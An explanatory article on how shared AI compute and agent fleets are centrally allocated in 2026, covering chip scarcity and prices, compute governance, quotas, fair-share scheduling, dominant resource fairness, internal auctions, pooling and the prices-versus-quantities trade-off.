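# Central Control of Shared AI Compute and Agent Fleets, and How Such Control Ends

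## What is being allocated, and what central control means

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. For most of 2026, they wanted more of it than they could get. In an open market, price determines much of who gets it. Inside a company, a ministry or an army, the decision often falls to a central allocator, a single authority that decides which users receive a shared resource and how much. The teams, agencies, companies or military services that ask for a share are its claimants. Governments put railways, metals and military aircraft under such authorities long before there was demand for AI chips.

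### Scarcity in 2026

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), processors first built for drawing images. Users buy them or rent them from cloud companies at an hourly rate. One widely quoted price is the rent on a one-year contract for the H100, an older chip from the US company Nvidia. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put that rent at $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By October 2026, SemiAnalysis put it 60% higher than a year earlier, according to *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, which Hindustan Times reprinted from The Wall Street Journal.

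A second set of prices also shows rents rising, although until late 2025 most of the market expected old chips to get cheaper as better ones arrived. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports data from the price tracker Ornn, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in October. Since January, rents had risen 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Neither source is disinterested, because SemiAnalysis arranges some chip rentals and Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies.

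The best evidence of a shortage is that customers could not rent chips even at the posted price, since a high price alone still leaves chips available to whoever pays it. Cloud companies that rent by the hour tend to keep their rates fixed for long periods, so when demand exceeds supply, they first run out of chips. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found no hourly capacity left for any type of GPU. When it looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none, and customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. By the autumn, cloud companies were demanding contracts of several years with as much as 30% paid in advance, and some start-ups had to find a guarantor. Supply could not grow quickly, partly because the chips need memory, which was also scarce. In August, The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure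 costs* reported that the research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay tight through 2027.

In November the market turned, at least for a while. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Chinese-language summary of that reporting, says that the hourly rent of the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and that an executive at one AI provider saw multi-year rents for some top chips drop by 30 to 40%. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants came to sell and 23% to buy. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some developers had committed to more than they could use.

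It is still unclear how far this undoes the shortage, since a fall of 8.8% reverses little of a rise of 120%. Three price indexes showed fairly stable rents into early December, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed in UDN's *周末鬼故事多一則？*. That would suggest the surplus comes from the wrong renters holding chips rather than from weak demand. But those indexes draw mostly on smaller cloud companies, while the largest ones dominate demand. Some of the surplus may also have a legal cause. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), a repost of market commentary, reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department stopped Chinese companies from renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, and that operators in South-East Asia then began offering their machines to other buyers. The B200's fall is measured from eight days before the rule, so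 it cannot show how much the rule contributed. In December Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* still reported GPU rents 20 to 70% above those of a year earlier.

Compute was scarce until October and somewhat easier to find by December. This matters for anyone designing a central allocator, because an authority that exists to ration chips loses its stated purpose once claimants can rent what they want elsewhere.

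### Compute, agents and agent fleets

Developers need a very large block of compute to train a model, then a small amount each time the model is used. Agents have greatly increased the demand for compute to run trained models.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with limited human direction. An agent fixing a fault in a program reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, perhaps for hours, whereas a chatbot asked about the same fault produces one reply. Each of the agent's steps uses processing time. An agent fleet is many agents running at the same time under one operator's management.

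A trained model is a very large file, and its operator can run many copies of it at once, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes. The hardware limits the number of copies. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. If a group of chips can process R tokens per second in total, and one working agent uses r tokens per second on average, the chips can keep about R/r agents at work. If R is one million and r is 50 (numbers chosen only to show the arithmetic), that makes 20,000 agents, and twice as many chips would support 40,000.

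In practice the relation is looser, because better software raises R on the same chips, an agent waiting for a slow tool uses almost no compute, and an operator may prefer fewer agents that reason for longer. But with a given model on a given day, a claimant who receives twice the compute can run roughly twice as many agents, so whoever divides the chips also decides how large a workforce each claimant has.

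In early 2026, the most visible source of new demand was systems of many agents that work in parallel and repeat their steps continuously, according to SemiAnalysis. Indian start-ups paid more for computing each month even though the price per token fell, and Mint lists agents that never switch off among the reasons. More broadly, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that over the year chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions, and that AI usage surged while spending on it slowed sharply. Spending is therefore a poor guide to how hard claimants will compete for chips. Token counts are better but imperfect, because a token from a small model takes less processing than one from a large model.

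### Why an authority can ration chips

An authority can ration only some of the inputs to AI. Chips are physical, and a chip busy with one claimant's work is unavailable to others, whereas data, algorithms and trained models copy easily and many people can use them at once. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, several universities and other institutes, base their case for governing AI through compute on this difference.

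They give four properties of compute. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work often needs thousands of high-end chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. It is excludable, because an authority can deny someone access to chips in a way that it cannot with ideas. It is quantifiable, so an authority can measure, report and verify how much someone has. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of companies dominating steps such as chip design, fabrication and the extreme ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits.

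Excludability has had the hardest test of these. The United States bans direct shipments of Nvidia's best chips to mainland China, but smugglers bring them in anyway. A server with eight B300 chips sold there for around $3 million in late 2026, against $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to reseller and listing prices collected by Freedom Bunker. Exclusion is therefore incomplete, but buyers in China pay two and a half to four times the American price. Two resellers reported waits of several weeks or longer, and a third, in Shenzhen, said his channels had long had no B300 servers to sell or rent. For an allocator, then, exclusion works as a steep surcharge and a delay, at least where the border is long and the profit is large. It is much easier for a company to keep one team off its own servers.

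Sastry and colleagues describe three ways policymakers could use these properties. Visibility means knowing who is developing and running advanced AI, for instance through an international register of chips or reports from cloud companies on large training runs. Allocation means influencing who builds which systems, and when. Enforcement means making sure that people follow the rules. The most far-reaching enforcement proposals include hardware that an authority could restrict remotely and training runs that cannot start until several parties consent.

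Their "allocation" includes slowing or speeding AI progress as a whole, as well as dividing a stock of chips among claimants. The three uses depend on one another. An allocator that does not know where the chips are cannot tell whether a claimant needs more, and one that cannot enforce its decisions can only advise.

The paper does not argue for central control, and it reports considerable disagreement among its authors over which mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. It lists the concentration of power as a risk, along with leaks of commercial secrets and threats to privacy. It also warns that progress in algorithms and hardware can weaken the controls, since a developer who needs less compute is harder to govern by controlling compute. Its proposed guardrails include leaving small-scale computing alone and periodically reviewing which technologies an authority controls. The periodic review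 comes closest to a procedure for giving power back.

### Four powers that go by one name

People who argue about "central control" of compute often have different powers in mind. An authority may own the chips, decide how much each claimant gets, choose what the chips or agents work on, or veto a use or a user without deciding what happens instead.

The Commerce Department's rule of 16 November is only a veto. It barred Chinese companies from renting chips in those foreign data centres, but the department did not own the chips, assign shares of them or set their tasks. The rule still changed who could use the chips, because those the Chinese companies could no longer rent became available to others, but no official chose who would get them.

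One company can also own compute that another uses. SpaceX owns a cluster of about 50,000 H200s that the AI developer Anthropic has been renting. Anthropic has decided not to renew, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%*, and SpaceX is now looking for another tenant from early 2027. An owner that hasn't leased out its compute normally starts with all four powers, including the power to refuse access. For example, Meta considered supplying Anthropic with chips this year but decided against it for the time being, people familiar with the matter told the Journal.

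People arguing for or against central control have to prove different things depending on which power they mean. Reasons for letting a government block dangerous training runs support a veto, but they don't show that the same government should own the data centres, let alone choose the research. Nor is an objection to state ownership an objection to a veto. Deciding shares also takes a different kind of judgement from using a veto, because the decider has to compare all the uses, including ones that claimants have every reason to exaggerate, rather than just recognise a bad one.

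### One company, one government, a group of states

Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for decision-makers at AI companies, lawmakers, and international coalitions of governments. This is convenient for listing policy tools, but it can hide how an allocator's position differs at each level.

Within one company, the allocator has authority because the company owns or leases the chips and employs the people who want to use them. It can move chips between projects without new legislation. Senior leaders can overrule it, as co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes does at Google by overriding the formal process. Employees who dislike the result can leave for a competitor.

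A government can allocate computers that it owns or pays for much as a company does, and national programmes that give researchers computing time work this way. It usually needs a statute or an emergency power to allocate private chips, and it may get no more than a veto. A company cannot escape a government's authority as easily as an engineer can leave a firm, although it can build abroad or lobby for a change in the rules.

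When a group of states controls compute jointly, its authority depends on its members' agreement. The chips are in some member's territory, under that member's police and courts, so a joint allocator can do little against a member that stops cooperating. The proposals at this level in the paper by Sastry and colleagues include the international chip register and a joint AI "megaproject". The megaproject requires much more trust, because members would have to let others decide how their chips, money or staff are used, while members of a register report what they have.

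The levels are also nested. A company's allocator divides the compute that government vetoes leave it, and a government that joins an international scheme may have to take chips from its own companies to meet its promises. Central control can therefore weaken at one level and strengthen at another. If a ministry stops setting quotas for each research team and instead gives every company one block of compute to divide as it likes, the ministry gives up some control, but a central allocator at each company's head office now decides what the teams get.

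### Reversal and capture

Reversal is the return of some or all allocation power from a central allocator to claimants, owners or a market. Anthropic's decision to let its lease on the H200s run out is not a reversal, because SpaceX was leasing them to a customer, not acting as a central allocator. A fall in chip prices is not a reversal either, because it may make an allocator pointless but leaves its powers intact.

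Because the four powers are separable, reversal is often partial. A government might sell its data centres but keep a veto over what the buyers train in them. It might stop deciding shares for ordinary research but keep deciding them for military work. Or it might suspend its powers but keep the right to resume them at short notice. In each case, a simple yes or no to whether control has ended would be misleading.

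Capture is the use of a central allocator's power to benefit a narrow group instead of to serve the purpose the allocator was set up for. Applying this definition requires a stated purpose. If the purpose was to finish one claimant's project first, giving that claimant half the chips is not capture, even if other claimants complain. Where the founders never wrote the purpose down, or wrote it so broadly that any decision fits, capture is very hard to tell from an ordinary quarrel over priorities.

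Capture can be partial too. An allocator may divide most of its compute by the published rules but approve every "urgent" request from a few well-connected claimants. Capture can also survive a reversal, or even result from one. If an authority hands its chips back on terms that only the largest companies can meet, the centre no longer holds the power to allocate them, but a narrow group still gets what it wanted.

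## Methods for dividing compute among competing users

An allocator needs a way to compare users' claims. It can have a committee set quotas, run a queue with priorities, apply a fairness formula to several resources at once, or set up an internal market where users in the organisation buy shares with budgets or credits. Computer scientists studied these methods on ordinary processors, mostly before anyone rationed AI chips, but the methods apply to any shared machines.

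### Committee quotas

A quota is a fixed amount of compute that an allocator assigns to a user for a stated period, such as 100,000 chip-hours for a quarter. Users submit proposals that describe their work and the compute it needs. A committee scores and ranks the proposals, then grants compute from the top of the list down until none is left, often giving less than was requested.

Scaling every request down in proportion gives teams a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a committee has 1,000 chips and two teams that each need 600. If both ask for 600, each gets 500. If one asks for 1,200, it gets 667 and the other gets 333. The other team will probably ask for 1,200 next time. Both then get 500 again, but the committee no longer knows what either of them needs. It could check requests against past use, but then a team has reason to use its whole grant before the quarter ends, whether or not it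 needs it, so that the next one isn't smaller.

Fixed grants also leave compute idle with some users while others need it. In the 1960s, MIT divided time on a shared IBM 7094 into separate allotments for the prime shift, weekends and other periods, and allotted disk space separately. Under such a scheme, some users exhaust one allotment first and others exhaust another, and neither group can use what the other has left.

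Google had trouble with manual quotas too. In *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2009), Stokely, Winget and colleagues wrote that such quotas work well on small systems with one kind of machine but badly on large, varied ones, because the operator needs to know too much about what everyone is doing. As a result, some clusters run short while others have machines to spare. They were arguing for their own auction, but the complaint is plausible for any company with hundreds of teams.

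### Priority queues and fair share

A priority rating is a rank that decides whose request the allocator serves first, but not how much compute each user gets. The simplest version sorts users into classes. Levinthal (1974), in *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources*, proposed about three classes for a research computer at Stanford, as an alternative to giving users a currency. He wanted the top class to hold only the main projects of users central to the computer's purpose, and to start small enough that the computer could comfortably handle all the work in that class. A high rank loses its value when too many people hold it, and officials who rationed metals in wartime had this problem on a much larger scale.

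Modern schedulers calculate the rank. Slurm, a program that many supercomputer centres use to run their queues, takes in jobs, each with a request for processors and time. It computes a priority for each job from up to nine factors, according to SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, part of the manual from the company that maintains the program. They include how long the job has waited, how large it is, and how much computing its owner has already had compared with what the centre promised. The last of these is fair share. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the formula as

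F = 2^(−U/S)

where S is the fraction of the machine that the administrator has assigned to the user and U is the user's fraction of all recent computing. A higher F moves the user's jobs up the queue.

A user with an assigned share of 20% who has accounted for 10% of recent computing has a U/S of 0.5 and an F of about 0.71. If they have used exactly 20%, F is 0.5, and at 40% it falls to 0.25. In the simplest case, a user with no past use has an F of 1. Past use counts for less over time, at a rate set by a half-life that the administrator chooses. With a half-life of one week, 1,000 processor-hours used a week ago count as 500 today. Slurm has used a different algorithm by default since its 19.05 release, but a centre can still choose this one.

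This method sets the order in which jobs run, so a user who is far over their share can still run jobs when nobody else is waiting. This avoids the unused allocations that quotas produce.

Users can game fair share by running work under someone else's name. If Slurm counted only each person's own use, a team that had overused the machine could submit its next job through a colleague who had used nothing. Slurm therefore counts part of an account's total use against each member. In an example from SchedMD, two colleagues share an account and are each entitled to 5% of the machine. One has used 25% of it and the other has never run a job, yet the second colleague's F is only 0.125. That is still far above the first colleague's 0.022, so the rule reduces the advantage of switching names but doesn't remove it. Such rules can also have unintended effects. Cox (2013) reported in *Ticket-based multifactor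 priority depends on user count in each account?* that, under an older variant of the formula, another user's priority plummeted after Cox joined that user's account and submitted a single job, which was on hold.

Fair share also gives users little reason to work at quiet times, because the formula above counts an hour on an idle machine the same as an hour on a crowded one. A user with a 25% share who has had the whole machine to themselves for a long stretch has a U of 1 and an F of about 0.06, even though no one else needed it. The penalty fades at a rate set by the half-life, but a user who expects a busy week may reasonably leave idle chips unused.

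If users set S themselves, each would ask for the highest value. Lai's HP Labs paper, *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets*, simulates this with ten users on one server. Honest users gave each task a weight equal to its value, while strategic users gave every task the maximum weight. The strategic users did well when the server was lightly loaded. Once the load saturated it, their total benefit fell to zero, because the server spent its time on tasks that missed their deadlines. Late tasks were worth nothing in this simulation, so the benefit would fall less where late results still have some value. Either way, someone other than the users has to choose S, and the users will lobby that person.

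### Dominant resource fairness

The fair-share formula above tracks only processor time, but a job may also need memory, storage and network capacity in different amounts. If one team needs mostly memory and another mostly processors, it isn't obvious what an equal division would be. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes extending an older rule, called max-min fairness, to handle such cases.

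With a single resource, max-min fairness gives each of n users 1/n of it and divides whatever someone doesn't want among the rest. In an example from Ghodsi and colleagues' slides, one of three users wants only 20% of a processor, so the other two get 40% each. For several resources, their method uses each user's dominant share, which is the largest fraction the user holds of any one resource. The allocator raises everyone's dominant share together until a resource runs out.

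Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory, and two teams want to run as many tasks as possible. Each tells the allocator what one task needs:

| | Needs per task | Fraction of processors | Fraction of memory | Dominant resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1 processor, 4 GB | 1/9 | 2/9 | Memory |
| Team B | 3 processors, 1 GB | 1/3 | 1/18 | Processors |

If Team A runs x tasks and Team B runs y, equal dominant shares require 2x/9 = y/3, so y = 2x/3. The processor limit is x + 3y ≤ 9. Substituting for y gives 3x ≤ 9, so the largest allocation is x = 3 and y = 2. Team A gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and Team B gets 6 processors and 2 GB. Each holds two thirds of its dominant resource. All the processors are busy, and 4 GB of memory stays free because neither team can use it without another processor.

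Both teams run more tasks than they would with half the cluster each. Half the cluster is 4.5 processors and 9 GB, which would let A run 2.25 tasks or B run 1.5 (the method allows fractions of a task). Ghodsi and colleagues show that, in general, no user would be better off if the allocator split every resource equally, and no user can get more by lying about what a task needs. In an earlier version of the work, from 2010, they also report that each of N users gets at least 1/N of some resource and that no user would prefer another's allocation.

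Lying about its needs would leave A worse off. If A claims that each task needs 6 GB, each of its tasks counts as a third of the memory, the same fraction that each of B's tasks takes of the processors, so the allocator gives both teams the same number of tasks. The processors run out at 2.25 tasks each. A now holds 13.5 GB, more than before, but it has only 2.25 processors, so it runs 2.25 tasks instead of 3 and cannot use the extra memory.

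The proof assumes that each user needs resources in fixed proportions and gains only from running more tasks. These assumptions don't hold for a team that can rewrite its software to use less memory and more processing, or for one that needs a single task finished tonight and doesn't care about the rest.

The protection also covers only lies about what a task needs. If A registers as two users with the same needs, the allocator raises three dominant shares instead of two, and this time memory runs out first. A's two halves together run about 4.2 tasks, up from 3, and B falls from 2 to about 1.4. A company can prevent this if it controls who counts as a team. A government that divides compute among firms may find it harder, since a firm can set up subsidiaries. A team can also always run worthless tasks, because a task's purpose doesn't affect the allocation.

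### Internal markets

In 1968 Ivan Sutherland described an auction for time on Harvard's PDP-1, an early shared computer. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (Ygge and Akkermans, 2011) recounts that each user received money according to the importance of their project, used it to bid for computer time, and learned over time how to bid properly. The price rose and fell with demand, and users on important projects could afford better access. The auction also avoided the periodic swings in use that often came with monthly allotments.

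In Google's 2009 auction, engineering teams used "budget dollars" to buy long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk in particular clusters, and could sell quotas they already held. Stokely and colleagues describe a bid as a list of bundles that a team would accept equally, such as the same set of machines in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay for any one bundle.

Google's software then ran what economists call a clock auction:

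1. It set a starting price for each resource in each cluster, equal to the resource's cost multiplied by a factor that was above 1 for crowded clusters and at most 1 for underused ones.
2. It worked out the cheapest acceptable bundle for each team, and dropped the team if even that bundle cost more than its limit.
3. It added up demand and raised the price of any resource that teams wanted more of than was on offer.
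4. It repeated the second and third steps until no resource had excess demand, then charged every winner the same price per unit.

A cluster might have 100 units on offer and three teams that each want 50, with limits of $300, $200 and $150 for the 50 units. At $2 a unit, all three stay in, so demand is 150 units. Once the price passes $3, the third team drops out and the auction ends. The other two pay just over $150 each, which is about half the first team's limit. The procedure produces an allocation that fits the supply, but not necessarily the most valuable one.

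Stokely and colleagues ran six experimental auctions over several months. Prices rose in clusters that had been oversubscribed. Most settled bids were for space in underused clusters, and most offers came from crowded ones. Some large teams sold their places in the most expensive clusters and moved, while others paid a large premium to keep growing there, apparently because moving would have meant reworking their software. In the last three auctions, 59%, 88% and 50% of trades went through.

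The paper reports a significant improvement in how fully Google used its machines but gives no figure for it. Teams moved toward idle clusters partly because Google set the starting prices to encourage it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that teams will move when prices give them a reason to, but weaker evidence that the auction found the right prices.

Teams also learned to bid strategically. Early on, some buyers bid very low, hoping nobody else would want Google's spare capacity. Some sellers asked for almost nothing, confident that competition among buyers would bring them a fair price. Later, teams tried to profit by buying at one auction and selling at another. Their bids also moved closer to market prices, and in the last auction that the paper tabulates, the median winning bid was within 0.1% of the price the team paid. This may just reflect experience, since teams could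 see provisional prices while they bid. But a team that bids the market price reveals only that the compute is worth at least that much to it, so the company learns little about which winning uses matter most.

*Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator*, by Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, reports strategic bidding in an auction that divided 312,148 hours on a network of 148 sensor nodes among 11 research projects over four months. Some researchers disliked not knowing whether they would win. AuYoung, Chun and colleagues (2007), in *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, therefore added a tax on savings and a "buy-it-now" option, which let users skip the auction for a higher price.

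The tax addresses a weakness of artificial money. A user with nothing to run this month can save credits and then outbid everyone next month. In a 2005 paper, *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, Shneidman, Ng and colleagues also warned that heavy users run out of credits and that granting credits to new users causes inflation. They suggested using real money instead, but admitted that researchers don't like to lose a machine to someone richer.

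The larger difficulty is that someone has to decide how many credits each user gets. Lai gives the example of two users, Alice and Bob, where Alice's income of credits is twice Bob's. Bob can outbid Alice when his work is urgent and hers is not, but if their workloads are similar, Alice still gets twice as much computing over the long run. The market improves the timing of each user's computing, but whoever sets the incomes decides the long-run shares. In the same simulation where strategic users wrecked a system of self-chosen weights, users who had to pay in credits did about as well as honest ones, but Lai had given everyone the same income.

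An internal market is therefore less decentralised than it looks. At Harvard, someone had to judge which projects were important before bidding began. Google's paper omits how the company divided the initial budget dollars, although a team with three times the budget can outbid a rival whose work is worth more to the company. The same question applies to the compute credits Google gives its researchers. An allocator can move credits from users who have many to users who have few, but Lai points out that this weakens everyone's incentive to spend carefully.

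### What the allocator must know about value

A committee has to estimate each project's value itself, before there are results, and mostly from documents written by people who want their projects approved. Committee review is the only one of the four methods in which the allocator considers what the work is for. If a company wants safety research to have compute that no product team would give up voluntarily, a committee can grant it.

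Fair share and dominant resource fairness divide compute without estimating what any job is worth. They treat a promising experiment and a test that someone forgot to switch off the same way if both belong to the same user and need the same resources. The allocator still has to set each user's share, even if all shares are equal, but it can do this once a year instead of for every job.

An auction relies on users' own estimates of what compute is worth to them, and users usually know the most about their own work. This was Google's strongest reason for using one. Some teams could easily move to another cluster and others couldn't, and without prices the company would have had to decide who should move while knowing little about the engineering involved.

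Ygge and Akkermans used a simulation of 100 offices sharing a supply of cold air to test how much of a market's advantage comes from information. Earlier researchers had reported that a market among the offices beat conventional controls. Ygge and Akkermans attributed this to the offices in that market having information about the whole building, and a conventional controller with the same information did much better than the market. They then designed a second market that performed as well as that controller, although each office used only its own data. So prices add little if a central allocator knows what every user needs.

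The allocator's job was easier in the simulation than it would be with teams competing for chips, because the simulated offices had no reason to lie. Still, a company with five large projects and one type of chip may know enough to let a committee decide, while one with hundreds of teams and dozens of clusters probably doesn't.

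## When pooling compute pays, and what AI companies have found

A company could give each team its own chips to use as it likes, and then it wouldn't have to compare the teams' claims. Pooling means the teams share one set of chips instead. This can save a lot of hardware, but someone has to decide which teams get less than they want when there aren't enough chips, and that person usually knows less about the work than the teams do.

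### How many chips a pool saves

A team's demand for compute varies from week to week, so a team with its own chips needs a reserve for busy weeks. Suppose each of n teams needs m chips on average, with a standard deviation (the typical variation around the average) of s. If each team keeps a reserve of z standard deviations, together they need

n(m + zs)

chips. In a pool, one team's busy week often coincides with another's quiet one. If the teams' demands are independent, the standard deviation of their total is √n·s, not n·s, so the pool needs only

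nm + z√n·s

chips. With 16 teams, an average of 1,000 chips, a standard deviation of 300 and a z of 2, separate stocks take 16 × 1,600 = 25,600 chips. The pool takes 16,000 + 2 × 4 × 300 = 18,400. The company saves 7,200 chips, or 28%, and all of that comes from the reserve, which shrinks from 9,600 to 2,400.

The pool also runs short less often. If demand follows a bell curve, a reserve of two standard deviations is enough in about 97.7% of weeks. But if 16 teams each keep their own reserve of that kind, there is a 31% chance that at least one of them runs out in any given week.

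Eppen (1979), in *Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, derived how much pooling saves when goods are stocked at several locations and the owner pays both for holding too much and for running out. The balance between those two costs determines how large z should be. AI companies find it hard to balance the two. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, spends 30 to 40% of his time on decisions about compute, according to Observer (2026), because having too much wastes money and having too little means turning customers away.

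Eppen's formula also includes the correlation in demand between locations, and the saving depends heavily on it. If every pair of teams has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of total demand is s√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)). A correlation of 0.2 doubles the pool's reserve, so it needs 20,800 chips, and at 0.5 it needs about 23,000. If demands are perfectly correlated, it needs 25,600, the same as separate stocks. Demand from teams in one AI company could easily be correlated, since a rival's launch can make all of them want more compute in the same month.

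Markakis's *Inventory Pooling* shows that Eppen's square-root result depends on conditions that some kinds of demand don't meet. For example, the calculations above would be a poor guide for a team that normally uses 1,000 chips but asks for 15,000 once a year.

They also assume that the company can get all the chips it wants, which many companies couldn't in 2026. Suppose it has only 12,800 for the same 16 teams. If it gives each team 800, an average of about 45 per team sit idle, because even a team that is usually short has some quiet weeks. That leaves roughly 725 idle chips across the company. If the teams' demands are independent, a pool would use nearly all of them, a gain of about 6%, far less than 28%. The allocator would still have to refuse a fifth of what the teams want in an average week.

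### Runs that need many chips at once

Pooling also helps when teams are all busy at the same time, because training a large model takes many chips working together. If a run needs 10,000 chips for a month, a team with only its own 1,600 would need more than six months at best, and by then the model may be out of date. An allocator with a pool of 18,400 chips can assign 10,000 to the run, but this leaves 8,400 for the other 15 teams, which want about 15,000 in a normal week.

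Small companies face a similar problem. Hindustan Times reports that one start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run last year and couldn't find a suitable contract. In July, Y Combinator launched a cluster for its start-ups to share. A pool suits a start-up that needs many chips for two months and few afterwards, provided the others don't all need theirs at the same time.

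### Knowledge that stays with the users

The classic argument against central allocation is about information. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) asked how planners of a whole economy could use knowledge that no single person has. He meant mainly knowledge of "particular circumstances of time and place", rather than the general knowledge that experts collect. His examples include a shipper who earns a living by filling the half-empty holds of cargo steamers, and someone who knows of an idle machine.

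Hayek argued that such knowledge can't reach a central authority as statistics. To compile statistics, officials lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. So the planner has to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". But that person doesn't know what everyone else needs, and Hayek thought prices could supply the missing information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, without having to know whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for the metal.

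A researcher with a share of a company's compute also knows things that don't appear in a usage report. She may have seen after one day that a week-long run isn't working, or know that her next job would run nearly as well on older chips. She has little reason to tell the allocator if she would lose chips as a result. If she pays for the chips, she has a reason to stop the run.

Hayek thought economic problems arise only when something changes. That is a serious difficulty for a central office that divides compute once a quarter while research plans change every week. But a company can track its chips far more closely than a ministry could track a country's tin. Its software can record every idle processor, though not why a job matters, so Hayek's argument applies more strongly to a central office that chooses between experiments than to one that finds unused machines and reassigns them.

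### When a price beats a quota

Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), doubted that prices have any general advantage inside an organisation, because a central office needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity. He also noted that companies almost never run themselves on internal prices. Ford and General Motors had tried it in a limited way about ten years earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. This only partly answers Hayek, because Weitzman had in mind a price that the centre sets and then keeps fixed for a while, whereas Hayek's price moves as people buy and sell.

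Weitzman's model shows when each method works better. To apply it to compute, let q be the number of chips that a team leaves free for the rest of the company. B(q) is what those chips are worth to everyone else, and C(q) is what the team loses by not using them. The centre can set a quota that fixes q, or it can charge for chips and let the team choose. If it knew both curves exactly, the two methods would give the same result. But it is unsure what the chips are worth to the team, so the methods differ, and the expected advantage of the price over the quota is approximately

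Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

where:

- σ² is the variance of the centre's error about the team's marginal cost, meaning what the team loses by giving up one more chip.
- C″ is the rate at which that marginal cost rises as the team gives up more chips. It is positive.
- B″ is the rate at which the value of one more free chip changes as more become free. It is negative, because each extra chip is worth less than the one before.

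The price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when C″ is larger than B″ without its minus sign.

The formula combines a gain and a loss. A team that faces a price keeps more chips if its work turns out to be more valuable than the centre thought, and gives more up if the work is less valuable. This flexibility is worth σ²/(2C″) on average. But it also makes the number of chips left for everyone else unpredictable, which causes a loss of −σ²B″/(2C″²). The centre's uncertainty about B drops out of the formula unless it is correlated with its uncertainty about C.

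Suppose first that the free chips go to other teams' ordinary experiments, where each extra chip is only a little less useful than the last. With q in hundreds of chips and value in thousands of dollars, take the invented values σ = 10, C″ = 2 and B″ = −0.5. Then Δ = 100 × 1.5/8 = 18.75, so the price is better by about $19,000.

Suppose the free chips run software that watches the company's AI agents for dangerous behaviour. With too few chips, some agents run unwatched, but once there are enough, extra chips add almost nothing. The value of another chip therefore drops sharply around that point, and B″ might be −10. With the other numbers unchanged, Δ = 100 × (−8)/8 = −100, so the quota is better by $100,000. Under a price, the team would typically miss the centre's target by 500 chips in either direction. Losing 500 chips does little harm to someone's experiments but a lot to the monitoring.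 Monitoring can use a lot of compute. OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*).

Weitzman's example of an emergency is a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might bring too few planes. He also favoured setting quantities over prices where many steps depend on one another. If a factory runs out of one specialised ball bearing, machines and materials stand idle. A large training run is similar when other teams have planned their work around the finished model, so the second benefit of pooling usually comes with a quota.

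Prices work better when there are many independent teams, because some will use more than the centre expected and others less, and these differences partly cancel out in the total. A shared pool is cheaper for the same reason. But this cancelling doesn't help if a single team's use can be dangerous by itself.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the formula also gives each government's best choice when governments that regulate pollution affect one another, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

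An outside market also strengthens the case for a price. If an organisation can freely buy and sell something at a fixed outside price, an extra unit is always worth that price, so B″ is zero. SpaceX is now close to this position as a seller. *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it earns more than half its money by renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google, while Elon Musk sidelines internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. Rent is a useful test for an internal project that is supposed to earn money soon, but a worse one for research whose results may take years, because a tenant pays only for what the chips are worth to the tenant.

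### Google's move away from internal prices

Google has tried both methods on its AI researchers. Until 2023 it had two AI labs: Google Brain, where researchers pursued their own projects with little supervision, and DeepMind in London, which was run more from the top. Each Brain researcher received credits to buy chips in an internal market where the price moved with demand, according to *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, a May 2026 Bloomberg article published in the Los Angeles Times. Some researchers pooled their credits without a central allocator, using a teammate's while that person slept or was on holiday.

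Google merged the labs in 2023 to catch up with competitors. It still keeps some compute for individual researchers, but less is available while it trains a large model, according to Andrew Dai, a former researcher there. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one large training run, and some people abandoned their work. Dai said researchers who want more compute now often pick short-term questions that might improve the next version of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

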